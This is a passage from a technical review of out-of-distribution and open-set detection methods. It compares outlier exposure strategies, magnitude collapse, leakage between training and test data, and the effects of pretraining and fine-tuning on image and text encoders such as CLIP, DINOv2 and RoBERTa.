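Bisgin and colleagues prefer the open-set classification rate curve to the AUROC. On the hard protocol, training with outliers gave a small gain. At the softmax-score threshold that accepts 10% of unseen pictures, the system accepted and correctly classified 54.0% of known pictures when trained without outliers, 54.9% when trained with outliers as an extra class, and 56.8% when trained with uniform targets for outliers.

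They concluded that uniform targets work better than an extra class. The comparison was uneven, though, because they gave outliers less weight when training the extra class, to keep them from swamping the known classes, but full weight when training with uniform targets.

### Mixed features as a substitute for outliers

In Dietterich and Guyer's test, many of the 80 auxiliary classes were closely related to the unseen ones. Koch and colleagues avoided this by splitting CIFAR-100 by its 20 groups of related classes. They used 12 groups as known, four as auxiliary and four as unseen, so no unseen class shared a group with an auxiliary class. They also tested face recognition, where each class is a person. One of their face datasets had 6,345 known people, 2,115 auxiliary and 2,115 unseen.

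Koch and colleagues kept the encoder fixed, trained six kinds of classifier on its features, and compared three ways of using the outliers. The first puts them all in one extra class. The second gives each outlier picture its own class, which creates too many classes to be practical for some classifiers. The third uses outliers only as counterexamples when drawing the boundary around each known class, so the classifier doesn't have to model what outliers have in common. For neural networks, they implemented the third method with the entropic open-set loss.

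Performance improved by up to 30% when the test included new pictures of the auxiliary classes. The improvement was generally smaller when the test included only unseen classes, which is consistent with the ImageNet results.

They then replaced the real outliers with mixtures of known pictures. Manifold mixup takes the features of two pictures from different known classes and computes a weighted average:

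$$f_{\text{mix}} = \beta f(x_1) + (1-\beta) f(x_2), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

Training treats a mixture of features from different known classes as an outlier. This can go wrong if the mixture lands inside another known class. For example, if three classes lie at 0, 1 and 2 along a line, an even mixture of the first and third lands on the second, and the classifier learns to reject members of that class. Koch and colleagues call this the occupation problem and filter out such mixtures. They found that mixed features were an excellent substitute for real outliers, and that the filter improved rejection further.

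Mixed features contain only information already in the features of known pictures. If they can replace real outliers, much of the benefit of real outliers probably comes from tighter boundaries around the known classes, not from information about other objects. The encoder was fixed here, so the finding doesn't extend to training in which outliers also change the encoder.

The CIFAR-100 encoder also had an advantage because it was pretrained on ImageNet before Koch and colleagues trained it further on the 60 known classes. They acknowledge that the pretraining data included all the CIFAR-100 classes, but defend the test because the images in the two datasets differ greatly in resolution, further training makes a network forget, and the final classifier was not trained on ImageNet. Even so, the features may still have contained information about the unseen classes.

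### When outliers look like known classes

Outliers close to the boundary of the known classes should be the most useful for training, since a porcupine detector learns more from squirrels than from buildings. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) found that these outliers can also damage the known classes if training uses uniform targets. The paper calls this effect magnitude collapse, because the feature vectors of some known classes shrink towards zero.

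Uniform targets encourage short feature vectors for outliers, and the objectosphere loss enforces them directly. Suppose the known classes are cats, dogs and trucks, and the outliers include vans so similar to trucks that the encoder gives both the same features. If trucks and vans are equally common, the loss is lowest when the network gives these features a truck probability of

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 = 0.67,$$

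and probabilities of 0.17 each for cat and dog. The truck logit then exceeds the other two by $\log 4 = 1.39$.

In the neural collapse example, a typical truck's logits differed by 9. If the last layer's weights stay the same, the feature vector therefore has to shrink to 15% of its former length, which lowers the truck logit from 6 to 0.9. No outliers resemble cats, so the cat logit stays at 6. A detector with a threshold of 3 would now accept typical cats and reject typical trucks.

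An extra class avoids the shrinking. For the same features, the best output is 0.5 for truck, 0.5 for "other" and almost nothing for cat and dog. Both the truck logit and the "other" logit must then be far above the remaining two, which requires a long feature vector. van den Bergh and colleagues make a related argument for pictures that the network can classify confidently. With $C$ outputs, the network gives one of them a probability above $1-\epsilon$ if

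$$\lVert f(x)\rVert > \frac{\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} + \log(C-1)}{g},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the highest logit and the next one, divided by the length of the features. For four outputs, a probability of 0.99 and a gap of 9 per unit of length, a length of 0.63 is enough. Because an extra class asks for high confidence on outliers as well as on known pictures, training tends to lengthen both. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it describes a tendency and doesn't guarantee long vectors.

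#### Evidence for the collapse

van den Bergh and colleagues reused the three ImageNet protocols and trained every network from scratch, so no encoder had seen the unseen classes beforehand. On the hard protocol, uniform targets and the objectosphere loss pulled the features of known classes towards zero. Known classes with shorter features were also accepted and correctly classified less often, and length explained up to 38% of the differences between classes.

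They reproduced the effect with handwritten characters. The digits were known, the letters a to m were outliers, and the remaining letters were unseen. A handwritten "i" or "l" can look like a 1, and a "g" like a 9. The table gives the percentage of known digits that each network accepted and classified correctly, with ranges covering the results for the different rejection scores.

| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
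|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 94.1–97.6 | 89.5–91.9 | 86.7–97.9 |
| Extra class | 67.0–94.8 | 92.4–95.6 | 95.2–99.5 |
| Uniform targets | 65.7–86.6 | 94.2–97.2 | 96.7–99.8 |
| Objectosphere loss | 58.1–88.7 | 93.6–95.3 | 97.7–99.6 |

Training with outliers worsened results for digit 1, as predicted, and improved them for most other digits. Results for digit 9 also improved, although the theory suggested they would get worse. The extra class also did badly on digit 1 with at least one score, so it doesn't always protect a known class that resembles some of the outliers. Some loss is unavoidable if a letter and a digit are indistinguishable.

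#### The two-stage remedy

The proposed remedy combines an extra class during training with a rejection score that accounts for the length of the feature vector. The score matters because a truck that resembles a van may get a softmax probability of only 0.5 but still have a long feature vector. One suitable score is PostMax, which divides the highest logit by the vector's length.

The next table shows the results with PostMax. The first number in each cell is the area under the open-set classification rate curve. The second is the share of all test pictures that the system got right at a fixed threshold, either by naming the correct known class or by rejecting a picture from an unseen class.

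| Training | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.767 / 86.6% | 0.688 / 79.4% | 0.789 / 79.1% |
| Extra class | 0.777 / 86.9% | 0.718 / 79.2% | 0.797 / 79.4% |
| Uniform targets | 0.774 / 84.2% | 0.679 / 73.3% | 0.770 / 75.5% |
| Objectosphere loss | 0.779 / 87.3% | 0.684 / 73.9% | 0.769 / 71.4% |

The extra class clearly did better than uniform targets on the middle and hard protocols. Both methods used the same outliers, so the way training uses outliers also affects the results. The choice of outliers, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the reason exposure fails on large benchmarks, can't alone explain the failure. Swin-B, a transformer network, showed a similar pattern on the middle protocol.

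The case for using outliers at all is weaker. The remedy increased the area under the curve by 0.010, 0.030 and 0.008 over training without outliers, when both used the same score. At the fixed threshold, it was practically no better on any protocol. Van den Bergh and colleagues don't report how much the ImageNet results vary between repeated runs, so the smallest of these gains may be due to chance.

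Exposure probably makes the fixed threshold too lenient in practice. The threshold is chosen on validation data, where the pictures to be rejected come from the auxiliary classes. An exposed network gives those pictures low scores, so even a lenient threshold seems safe, but pictures of unseen classes get higher scores and pass. On the hard protocol, a network trained with an extra class and using the softmax score handled 70.7% of test pictures correctly, compared with 78.2% for a network trained without outliers.

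PostMax may also exaggerate the harm from uniform targets. It relies on unseen pictures having longer feature vectors than known ones, but uniform targets tend to shorten the vectors of unseen pictures. Van den Bergh and colleagues tried multiplying by the length instead of dividing by it, and uniform targets still did harm on large benchmarks. With the softmax score, however, the area on the hard protocol was almost the same when training without outliers (0.781) as with uniform targets (0.777) or an extra class (0.778).

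None of these problems appeared on small benchmarks. In a test with four known CIFAR-10 classes and 50 unseen CIFAR-100 classes, all three ways of using outliers raised the softmax score's area under the curve from 0.904 to about 0.96.

The results also reverse Bisgin and colleagues' earlier finding that uniform targets beat an extra class. Several people worked on both studies, which used the same protocols, but the newer one trained its networks with a different optimiser. Its networks also classified known pictures more accurately, for example 85.7% instead of 77.7% on the hard protocol without outliers. The ranking of the two methods therefore seems to depend on how well the network is trained and which score it uses.

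### Larger outlier collections and more elaborate methods

Uniform targets act on the network's output. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use outliers to shape the features directly. Their method, RecOE, learns one set of directions that describes known features well and another that describes outlier features well. Write $\hat f$ for a picture's features after rescaling and centring, and $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{aux}}$ for the matrices that contain the two sets of directions. The part of the features that a set fails to capture is

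$$E_j(x) = \lVert \hat f_j - U_j U_j^\top \hat f_j \rVert^2, \qquad j \in \{\text{in}, \text{aux}\},$$

and the rejection score is $E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$. A familiar picture should fit the known directions well and the outlier directions badly, which gives it a high score.

The main test treated all thousand ImageNet classes as known and took its outliers from the wider ImageNet collection. The table averages results over photographs of living things, two collections of scenes, and textures.

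| Method | Uses outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.767 | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 0.881 | 49.5% |
| Uniform targets | Yes | 0.816 | 61.9% |
| RecOE, encoder fixed | Yes | 0.882 | 46.8% |
| RecOE, encoder also trained | Yes | 0.911 | 36.3% |

Ordinary exposure did better than the softmax baseline but much worse than Mahalanobis++, a score that needs no outliers. RecOE with a fixed encoder was about as good as Mahalanobis++, and training the encoder too improved it further. This suggests that the outliers improved the features, but the same training also raised accuracy on the known classes from 68.7% to 75.7%, which may explain part of the gain.

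Shen and colleagues also ran a test that drew both known pictures and outliers from ImageNet, with 100 classes as known and 800 others as outliers. Uniform targets had the better AUROC (0.858, against 0.808 for RecOE), but RecOE had the better FPR95 (63.6%, against 69.2%).

Shen and colleagues give no result for a network trained without outliers in this setting, so we can't tell whether training on the 800 outlier classes helps a network reject classes that remain unseen. The test pictures also came from the same four outside collections as before. The remaining 100 ImageNet classes would have been a better choice, because a network can't reject them merely by detecting that they come from another source.

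### Leakage between training and test

Leakage means that training provides information about the test that would not be available in use. The simplest form is a class that appears in both the auxiliary outliers and the test classes meant to be unseen. This is hard to avoid with very large collections. The wider ImageNet collection contains many kinds of plants and animals, so some of the species in the test may have been among the outliers, or close to them. RecOE did best on photographs of living things, with an FPR95 of 7.9% compared with 50.2% for Mahalanobis++. On textures, RecOE had an FPR95 of 55.1% and Mahalanobis++ had 5.7%.

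Outliers and test pictures can also share traces of how they were prepared. Shen and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 test that uses TinyImageNet pictures as outliers, with results for uniform targets and the softmax baseline taken from an earlier study whose setup they follow. On a set of scene photographs resized to the format of the test, FPR95 fell from 53.6% for the softmax baseline to 0.0% with uniform targets. On Places365, which also consists of scenes, it fell only from 60.8% to 44.9%. If the network had learned what distinguishes scenes from animals and vehicles, it should have done well on both. The 0.0% on the resized set suggests that the network responded to traces of resizing that these pictures shared with the outliers, though nobody tested this directly.

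Pretraining can also expose a model to unknown classes, though less obviously. An encoder that has already learned to recognise airplanes will probably produce distinctive features for them, even if the final classifier is never trained on them. The CIFAR-100 test by Koch and colleagues had this weakness.

The ImageNet protocols of Bisgin and colleagues close the first two routes. They take separate known, auxiliary and unseen classes from a single collection, and use the unseen classes only in the final test, never to choose settings. van den Bergh and colleagues closed the third route by training from scratch. In their handwriting test, they also replaced the usual digit collection with a version prepared in the same way as the letters. The usual digits look sharper and thinner than the letters, and a network could have used this difference to reject letters without recognising their shapes.

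These precautions still allow outliers that are related to the unseen classes. Someone building a truck detector may collect vans and buses because similar vehicles are likely to turn up. That is sensible, and becomes leakage only if the choice is based on knowledge of the test set rather than of the application.

### A test on diseased apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tests exposure on a practical problem with a small dataset. The classifier sorts 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 pictures of objects outside the usual thousand ImageNet classes, and the test outliers were pictures of cars, textures and flowers. All networks started from an encoder trained on ImageNet.

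| Training and score | Accuracy on leaves | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class, no outliers | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Uniform targets | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy score, trained with outliers | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

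The last three columns are AUROCs, and the accuracy is an average over the five classes. The ordinary classifier was worse than guessing at rejecting cars and flowers, which means it was usually more confident about them than about leaves. The energy method trains the classifier to give known pictures and outliers energy scores on opposite sides of a gap. Applying the energy score to the ordinary classifier without this training hardly helped, so training on outliers must have changed the classifier itself, not just the formula used to score its outputs.

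Much of the gain was possible without outliers, however. Replacing the softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs raised the AUROC for flowers from 0.415 to 0.794, and training on outliers with uniform targets gave only a slightly higher score.

The network with an extra class for outliers was almost perfect. Shah treats its result as an approximate upper bound because it learns from labelled outliers, but the networks using uniform targets and the energy method were trained on the same 1,600 pictures. The difference may have more to do with the training procedure than with the labelled outliers, since the extra-class network was trained from the ImageNet encoder, while the other two methods slightly adjusted the finished leaf classifier.

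Shah also tested WOODS, a method that learns from an unlabelled mixture of leaves and other pictures, such as a system in use might collect, so nobody has to sort the pictures first. Its AUROCs, between 0.762 and 0.874, were clearly better than the ordinary classifier's, but accuracy on leaves fell to 91.6%.

This test doesn't measure how well the classifier rejects a leaf with a disease it has never seen, which is the harder and more important case for a grower. A flower differs from a diseased leaf in shape, colour and background, so a network can reject it by learning what leaves look like in general. A new disease might differ from the known ones only in the colour or edges of a few spots. Rejecting it would be closer to the hard ImageNet protocol, where exposure helped little.

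### The cost for known classes

Exposure usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images of known classes only slightly. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy on CIFAR-10 fall from 95.5% to 94.2%. On the hard ImageNet protocol, training with uniform targets lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.6%, while training with the extra class barely changed it.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger under covariate shift, when known objects look different from the training pictures. In their 2025 critique of detection methods, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on such pictures was more than 10 points lower after exposure. One possible reason is that a blurred truck loses some of the features that identify it as a truck. A network trained to flatten its predictions whenever those features are weak may treat it like an outlier.

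Wang and colleagues measured recognition and rejection together under covariate shift. A network should accept a blurred picture of a dog if it identifies the dog correctly, and reject the picture if it mistakes the dog for a cat. Their measure counts both outcomes as successes and averages the success rate over all thresholds. With the maximum logit, the average was 0.658 for ordinary training and 0.611 after exposure to YFCC15M. With the softmax score, the averages were 0.661 and 0.623.

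## Broad pretraining as indirect exposure

An encoder pretrained on hundreds of millions of web photographs has seen boats and bicycles, and almost certainly airplanes. Unlike in outlier exposure, nobody labeled these as examples to reject. A classifier of cats, dogs and trucks that uses this encoder may still reject airplanes because the encoder learned about wings from airplane photographs.

In *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection*, Perera and Patel (2019) pointed out that any detector built on pretrained features implicitly uses the outside data from pretraining. They proposed using this data explicitly, by training one network to classify both the known classes and a large reference collection. Features that respond to the reference classes then count as evidence against every known class. In their example, an ordinary network gave playing cards a high score for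 the calculator class, while in the jointly trained network the cards also activated extra features.

Many researchers now start from a pretrained encoder. Some freeze it and measure how far a new input lies from the known ones. Others fine-tune it, continuing its training on the labelled known classes. With image-text models, they can also compare a picture directly with the names of the known classes. For these models, *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) counts a class as unknown if it is missing from the task's list, even if the pretraining data included it. This definition suits a user who only wants to reject classes outside the list, such as airplanes, but a good result then doesn't show that a detector can handle classes its encoder never trained on.

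### Larger encoders and more data

In their critique of detection methods, Li and colleagues asked whether scale removes the failures they had found in ordinary classifiers. They compared twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to ViT-G/14, the largest of the DINOv2 models, which learn from unlabelled images. For each network, they trained the linear oracle probe to separate ImageNet features from ImageNet-OOD features.

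The error from indistinguishable features shrank very slowly with scale. Even for ViT-G/14, the probe's AUROC was below 0.95, though a nonlinear probe might do better. The best of six usable scores performed worse than the probe for every network. Choosing the feature directions with help from the unseen-class images closed much of that gap. Broad pretraining therefore reduced both failures without eliminating either.

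The remaining errors are large in practice. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 80% with a ResNet-50 and 45% with ViT-G/14.

Li and colleagues also plotted the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability against accuracy for 54 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, some of the most accurate networks had a much higher AUROC than others of nearly the same accuracy. The networks with higher AUROC had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, so the supposedly unseen classes had been labelled classes in their pretraining. The difference suggests that this overlap can matter a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because ImageNet-21K also adds millions of pictures of other things.

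### One language model before and after fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared the same encoder before and after training on the known classes. They used RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on unlabelled text, and measured the distance from a new text to the known ones. Their nearest-neighbour score is

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert,$$

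where $z(x)$ is the feature vector rescaled to length one and $z_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the known training texts. They also used the Mahalanobis score. The table gives AUROCs for the frozen encoder and for the same encoder after ten epochs of fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

| Known texts | Texts to reject | Nearest neighbour: frozen / fine-tuned | Mahalanobis: frozen / fine-tuned |
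|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic test | 1.000 / 0.922 | 1.000 / 0.945 |
| Newsgroup posts | Requests to a digital assistant | 1.000 / 0.953 | 1.000 / 0.964 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews from another collection | 0.967 / 0.865 | 0.996 / 0.893 |
| News in some categories | News in other categories | 0.816 / 0.925 | 0.550 / 0.877 |

The frozen encoder was close to perfect at detecting outliers from another domain, and fine-tuning made it worse. For new classes within the same domain, fine-tuning helped. Without it, the Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing.

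The film reviews show why the near-perfect figures are weak evidence about detecting unseen classes. Both collections have the same two classes, positive and negative, so they differ only by a covariate shift, yet the frozen encoder separated them with an AUROC of 0.996. It apparently represents a text's source or style much more strongly than its class.

Uppaal and colleagues found that in the frozen encoder's features, the centres of the known news categories were on average only 3 degrees apart, while a typical item lay 9 degrees from its own category's centre. All the news formed one cluster, so items from an unseen category fell inside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the centres were 89 degrees apart and a typical item lay 34 degrees from its category's centre. The known categories' labels had taught the encoder to represent topic, which also helped with unseen topics.

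The same change makes detection worse when the outliers come from another domain. With one form of fine-tuning, the AUROC for the logic-test sentences fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommended stopping early. Their comparison of losses within the news domain is less useful, because all eight printed results are the same for cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training, which looks like a copying error.

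A poor result from a frozen encoder can also come from how the score summarises a text. Language models produce one feature vector for each token, a word or part of a word, and many detectors average these vectors. Suppose known texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts have tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The tokens differ, but both averages are (0, 0). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with learned weights that can pick out particular tokens. On a model that summarises BBC news, this raised the AUROC for rejecting CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.690 to 0.975 without changing the encoder or training on any outliers. The rejected articles differ from the BBC ones in source more than in class, so it is unclear whether the method helps reject new topics within one source.

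### Newer results on text and images

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) challenged the view that detecting near classes requires fine-tuning. They froze recent encoders and fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all the known inputs, without using class labels. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's mean for three sizes of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2.

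| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unseen | ImageNet-200 known, close ImageNet classes unseen | ImageNet-200 known, NINCO unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A second detector trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features. Averaged over the two ImageNet-200 tests, its result differed from that of the Mahalanobis score by 0.093 with the small encoder, but by only 0.005 with the large one. With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unseen, this detector reached 0.943, close to the 2021 results from fine-tuned vision transformers that had supported the older view.

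The large encoder averages 0.887 on the two ImageNet-200 tests. Wan and colleagues' best classifier for the same known classes reached 0.856 on near classes after explicit exposure to the other 800 ImageNet classes. The networks differ too much for a fair comparison, but pretraining without rejection labels can evidently help at least as much as training on a deliberate collection of outliers.

For text, Barkley and colleagues used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of which fit none of the known purposes. A frozen BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 0.791 with the Mahalanobis score. The best further-trained BERT reached 0.821, and the frozen Qwen3-4B, a much larger and newer model, reached 0.903.

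This weakens the case for fine-tuning but doesn't overturn the finding of Uppaal and colleagues. A large frozen model did better than an older adapted one, but that doesn't show whether fine-tuning Qwen3 on the known purposes would have helped it further. The adapted versions of BERT also didn't use the labels of the known classes, and those labels were what helped in the news test. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a study of LLaMA language models found that they detect outliers well without fine-tuning and that fine-tuning on known data can still improve them.

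Another option is to give a language model the list of known classes and let it answer directly. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku, given no training examples, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On a set of air-travel requests, RoBERTa was more accurate (95.9% against 84.1%). Claude was better at recognising requests outside the list and identified 85.6% of them.

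The evidence from images is similar to that from text. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested frozen encoders with ImageNet's classes as the known classes. DINOv2 with the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.3% across four image collections, one of living things, two of scenes and one of textures. The image-text model SigLIP had 54.2%. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the thousand ImageNet classes worsened detection on three of the four collections. All four come from outside ImageNet, so this result resembles the cross-domain tests on text, where fine-tuning also worsened detection.

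Zhao and colleagues report an even lower FPR95, 8.9%, for the frozen encoder on ImageNet-O and NINCO, which they describe as more challenging. Li and colleagues found 45% for a larger DINOv2 model on ImageNet-OOD, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The scores and test images differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat near classes as solved based on one benchmark.

Rejection may also depend on how much of the encoder fine-tuning changes. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) found that fine-tuning only a small number of parameters significantly improved rejection by CLIP, a widely used image-text model. This may teach the model which differences matter for the known classes while leaving most of its pretrained features intact.

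### Proposed names as outliers

CLIP consists of a picture encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To classify a picture, the system compares its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a truck", and it can reject the picture if no known name fits well. This requires the names of the known classes, but no pictures of them, and a text encoder that has learned what the names refer to. *ReMaD* (2026) argues that this limits such detectors to subjects covered by the model's training, and instead collects statistics from frozen features of known examples.

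CLIP can match a picture of an airplane to "truck" much better than to "cat" or "dog" when "airplane" is not on its list of class names. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP detected unseen classes much better when they added the true names of those classes to the list. These names aren't known in advance, so they asked a language model to guess them. For near classes, they asked for things that look like a given known class but belong to another group, such as a zebra for a horse. For finer distinctions, they asked for other members of the same group, such as bird species missing from the list.

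Write $s_i(x)$ for the cosine between the picture and name $i$, with $K$ known names followed by $L$ proposed ones. The rejection score is

$$S(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i - \beta \max_{K < i \le K+L} p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L} e^{s_j(x)}},$$

with $\beta = 0.25$. A good match with a proposed name lowers the score in two ways: it takes probability away from the known names, and it adds a penalty.

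Suppose an airplane picture has cosines of 0.24 with "truck", 0.20 with "cat" and 0.19 with "dog", and a truck picture has cosines of 0.29, 0.20 and 0.19 with the same labels. The airplane picture also has cosines of 0.28 with "airplane", 0.23 with "bus" and 0.22 with "tractor". The truck picture has cosines of 0.25 with "bus", 0.24 with "tractor" and 0.29 with "lorry". Multiplying the cosines by 100 before the softmax, as CLIP's own classifier does, makes the differences easier to see.

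| Picture | Proposed names | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | None | 0.98 |
| Airplane | Airplane, bus | −0.23 |
| Airplane | Bus, tractor | 0.59 |
| Truck | Bus, tractor | 0.97 |
| Truck | Bus, tractor, lorry | 0.37 |

If the language model guesses "airplane", the picture is easy to reject. If it doesn't, the names "bus" and "tractor" still help a little, because the airplane looks about as much like a bus or a tractor as it does like a truck. If the proposed names matched the picture less well, the score would stay close to 0.98 and the detector would accept the airplane, just as it would without any proposed names.

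A guessed name can also do harm if it is a synonym for a known class. Cao and colleagues remove guessed names that match a known name letter for letter, but this would leave "lorry" on the list of rejects when "truck" is a known class. An image of a truck then scores lower than an image of an airplane, an unknown class whose name the language model missed.

Their experiments include a row with the true outlier names, which shows how much detection suffers when the proposed names miss them. With 101 dishes as the known classes and textures as the outliers, FPR95 was 4.0% for softmax matching with known names only, 2.5% with proposed names and 0.6% with the true ones. With bird species as the known classes and scenes as the outliers, the proposed names gave 0.37%, no better than the 0.35% from the maximum logit over known names.

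Most of these far tests were nearly solved already. Averaged over four known collections and four kinds of outlier, FPR95 was 0.69% for the maximum logit and 0.21% with proposed names. Reported improvements over earlier work were larger for ImageNet, at 12.7 percentage points, and for tests where half the classes of a single collection were unseen, at 3.6 points. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) replaced the text-only language model with one that also accepts images and did better on far outliers, though in one comparison the older method's FPR95 was already at most 2.1%.

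On the split collections, the language model's good guesses may also partly reflect knowledge of the test. The lists of bird species and car models in these benchmarks have been on the web for years, so the model may have trained on the names of the classes it has to guess.

### Overlap between pretraining and test classes

Pretraining on data that resembles the outliers doesn't always help a model detect them. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) froze encoders pretrained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier for a new set of known classes. They used other ImageNet classes as outliers so that the outliers would resemble the pretraining data. The table compares ordinary supervised pretraining with MoCo v2, which uses no labels. Each cell gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, then that of the nearest-neighbour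 score on the same features.

| Known classes | Supervised pretraining | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.800 / 1.000 | 0.492 / 1.000 |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 0.975 / 0.979 | 0.854 / 0.964 |

The softmax score did far worse with MoCo v2 than with the supervised encoder, even though the two encoders' accuracies on the known classes were within about two percentage points of each other. The score was similarly weak with CLIP. Miyai and colleagues explain that supervised pretraining gathers each outlier class into a tight cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions of the known classes. Without labels, the outliers remain scattered, and some land where the new classifier is confident. The supervised encoder's pretraining also included the labels of the outlier classes, an advantage that a real detector might lack.

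The nearest-neighbour score recovered most of the loss, so the frozen features did contain information that separates the known classes from the outliers. The Caltech-101 comparison is more convincing evidence of this than the perfect CIFAR-100 figures, which exaggerate it. CIFAR-100's tiny pictures are blurred after enlargement and the ImageNet outliers are sharp, so a detector could separate them without recognising any object.

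Wang and colleagues measured how close each test dataset was to 15 million of CLIP's pretraining images and found no clear link between this closeness and how well CLIP detected unseen classes. Those images are only about 4% of the pretraining data, so a dataset far from them may still be close to the rest. Using the same 15 million images as auxiliary outliers made CLIP worse. They suggest that pushing these images away from the known classes damaged the features CLIP had learned from them.

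Overlap between the pretraining data and the unseen classes can therefore raise or lower a result, and for most large encoders only the developer can check how much there is. Isolating the effect of this overlap would require two encoders trained in the same way on the same number of pictures. One training set would exclude every picture and caption of the test's unseen classes, and the other would exclude the same number of unrelated pictures. The difference in AUROC on the unseen classes would measure the effect of indirect exposure. The test would also have to draw known and unseen pictures from one collection. Some runs would have to exclude close relatives of the unseen classes as well, since an encoder can learn shared features such as wings from birds or gliders.

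Filtering web-scale data this thoroughly takes a lot of work, and airplanes in the background of unlabelled pictures are hard to find. An easier alternative is to test on things that didn't exist when pretraining ended, such as newly released car models, though these usually resemble older ones. If a language model proposes names, its training would also have to predate the unseen classes. Lang and colleagues and van den Bergh and colleagues avoided the problem by training from random weights, but their networks lacked the broad features that make pretrained encoders attractive.
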